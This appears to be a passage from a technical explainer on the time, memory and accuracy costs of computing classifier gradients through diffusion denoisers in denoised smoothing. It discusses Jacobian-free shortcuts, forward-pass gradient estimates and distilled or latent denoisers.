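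Denoising in many steps takes far longer than denoising in one. For classification without gradients, Sastry and colleagues report 4.75 seconds per picture for a multi-step method, against 0.5 seconds for all nine of their one-step copies. In the tests of Lei and colleagues, *DensePure* took 17 minutes per certificate with one run of the denoising process per noisy copy, and 52 minutes with five. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses 20 denoising steps for each draw, with the same ImageNet denoiser as Carlini and colleagues. *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) reduced the time for one picture from 0.92 to 0.23 seconds by using a faster, ten-step solver.

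Computing gradients through more denoising steps also takes more memory. *GAS* (2025), which trains faster samplers by backpropagating through them, used 19 gigabytes with four denoiser calls on CIFAR-10 and 35 gigabytes with ten. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie and colleagues avoided this growth by solving a second equation backwards to obtain the gradient. This method keeps memory constant, but every step still takes time.

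### Leaving out the Jacobian

The simplest shortcut is to treat J as the identity matrix. The program still denoises the picture, but it stops the backward pass there and uses the classifier's gradient g unchanged. Computing a gradient then takes little more computation than one forward pass through the denoiser, and the program doesn't have to keep the denoiser's activations in memory. *Injecting Measurement Information Yields a Fast and Noise-Robust Diffusion-Based Inverse Problem Solver* (2025) reports that its Jacobian-free method uses at least six times less memory than methods that need the Jacobian.

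Omitting the denoiser's Jacobian, J, discards the filter that is supposed to make the gradient recognisable. This shortcut has worked well elsewhere, notably in DreamFusion, which adjusts 3D objects until their rendered views are plausible under a diffusion model. *Physics3D* (2024) follows DreamFusion in omitting the Jacobian, because it takes a lot of computation and is poorly conditioned at low noise. But in these methods J would multiply the diffusion model's error in predicting the noise, not the gradient of an off-the-shelf classifier.

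Researchers disagree about how much is lost by replacing the denoiser Jacobian J with the identity. *StressDream* (2026), a method for steering video models, relies on an earlier observation that J is nearly diagonal and often close to a multiple of the identity. If J were exactly a multiple of the identity, it would only rescale g, and the speckle would remain. *JaRS* (2026) instead describes each row of J as weights for averaging a pixel with its neighbours. It finds that at intermediate noise the weights in a row usually add up to about one, so the averaging preserves the mean.

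Both descriptions can be useful, depending on the vector. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) splits the product for a related Jacobian into two parts:

Jᵀg = (Jᵀ1) ⊙ g + r

Here 1 is a vector of ones, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and r depends on how much g varies among the pixels that influence each other. Suppose J replaces each value in a row of pixels with the average of five neighbouring ones. If g is constant, J leaves it unchanged and r is zero. If g alternates between +1 and −1, J shrinks it so that it alternates between +0.2 and −0.2, while the first term alone still gives +1 and −1. The identity is therefore a good substitute for J when g is smooth, but a poor one when g is speckled.

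Results from image restoration and generation are mixed too. *Coupled Guidance for Flow Matching* (2026) finds that replacing J with the identity makes one guidance method more stable but limits its performance on some tasks. Before using this shortcut for a classifier, one can compute both g and Jᵀg for a few noisy copies. A cosine similarity near 1 means the shortcut barely changes the gradient's direction.

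### Gradients from forward passes alone

As with the vote share, forward passes alone are enough to estimate the averaged gradient. Let h be the log-probability of the class for a noisy copy x₀ + δ, and let h̄ be its average over draws. The gradient of that average with respect to the clean picture x₀ is

∇h̄ = E[δ (h − h̄)] / σ²

If the class becomes more probable when the noise brightens a pixel, the gradient at that pixel is positive. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) derives an estimator based on this principle to avoid backpropagating through a diffusion model, but doesn't use it in its experiments. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) uses the same principle to explain classifiers whose internals are inaccessible.

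The formula includes the effect of J automatically. Its weakness is random error. Each draw changes all n colour values at once but returns a single number. In the best case, when h changes linearly with the noise, the estimate from N draws has a cosine similarity of about 1/√(1 + n/N) with the true average:

| Forward passes | CIFAR-10 (n = 3,072) | ImageNet (n = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
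| 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.985 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.998 | 0.93 |

On CIFAR-10, the 100,000 passes used for a certificate could also supply a good averaged gradient, if the program keeps the class probabilities and the random seeds. On ImageNet, 10,000 passes are far too few for a detailed gradient. Averaging the estimate over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels reduces n to 2,352 and raises the best-case similarity to 0.90 for the coarse part of the gradient, but the outlines and textures that make a gradient recognisable would mostly disappear.

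### Smaller, latent and distilled denoisers

A smaller denoiser uses less time and memory, but its Jacobian may filter the classifier's gradient less well. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) finds that models that generate better images have Jacobians with larger leading eigenvalues. Training that changed these eigenvalues also improved generation. A weaker denoiser might therefore suppress some gradient directions that a better one would pass, although the paper doesn't test classifier gradients.

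Latent diffusion models save computation by denoising a compressed version of the picture. They are designed for Gaussian noise in that compressed version, but Gaussian noise on the pixels doesn't stay Gaussian when an encoder compresses it. Tweedie's formula then no longer gives the average clean picture behind the noisy pixels, and the covariance formula for J also fails. The gradient also has to pass back through the decoder that restores the picture and then through the encoder. *GAS* avoids running a decoder during training because of the extra memory.

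Distillation usually trains a model to do in a few steps what the original does in many. This pipeline already uses a single step, so distillation saves compute only if the new network is also smaller. It can also distort a model's derivatives more than its images. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) compared SDXL-Lightning, a distilled four-step image generator, with the original model, which has the same architecture. The relative error was 0.75 for the outputs but 25 for the Jacobian, or 3.3 after removing outliers. That Jacobian is taken with respect to the text prompt, not noisy pixels, so the size of the error may not carry over. The result still shows that a distilled model's derivatives need to be checked separately, even if its images look right.
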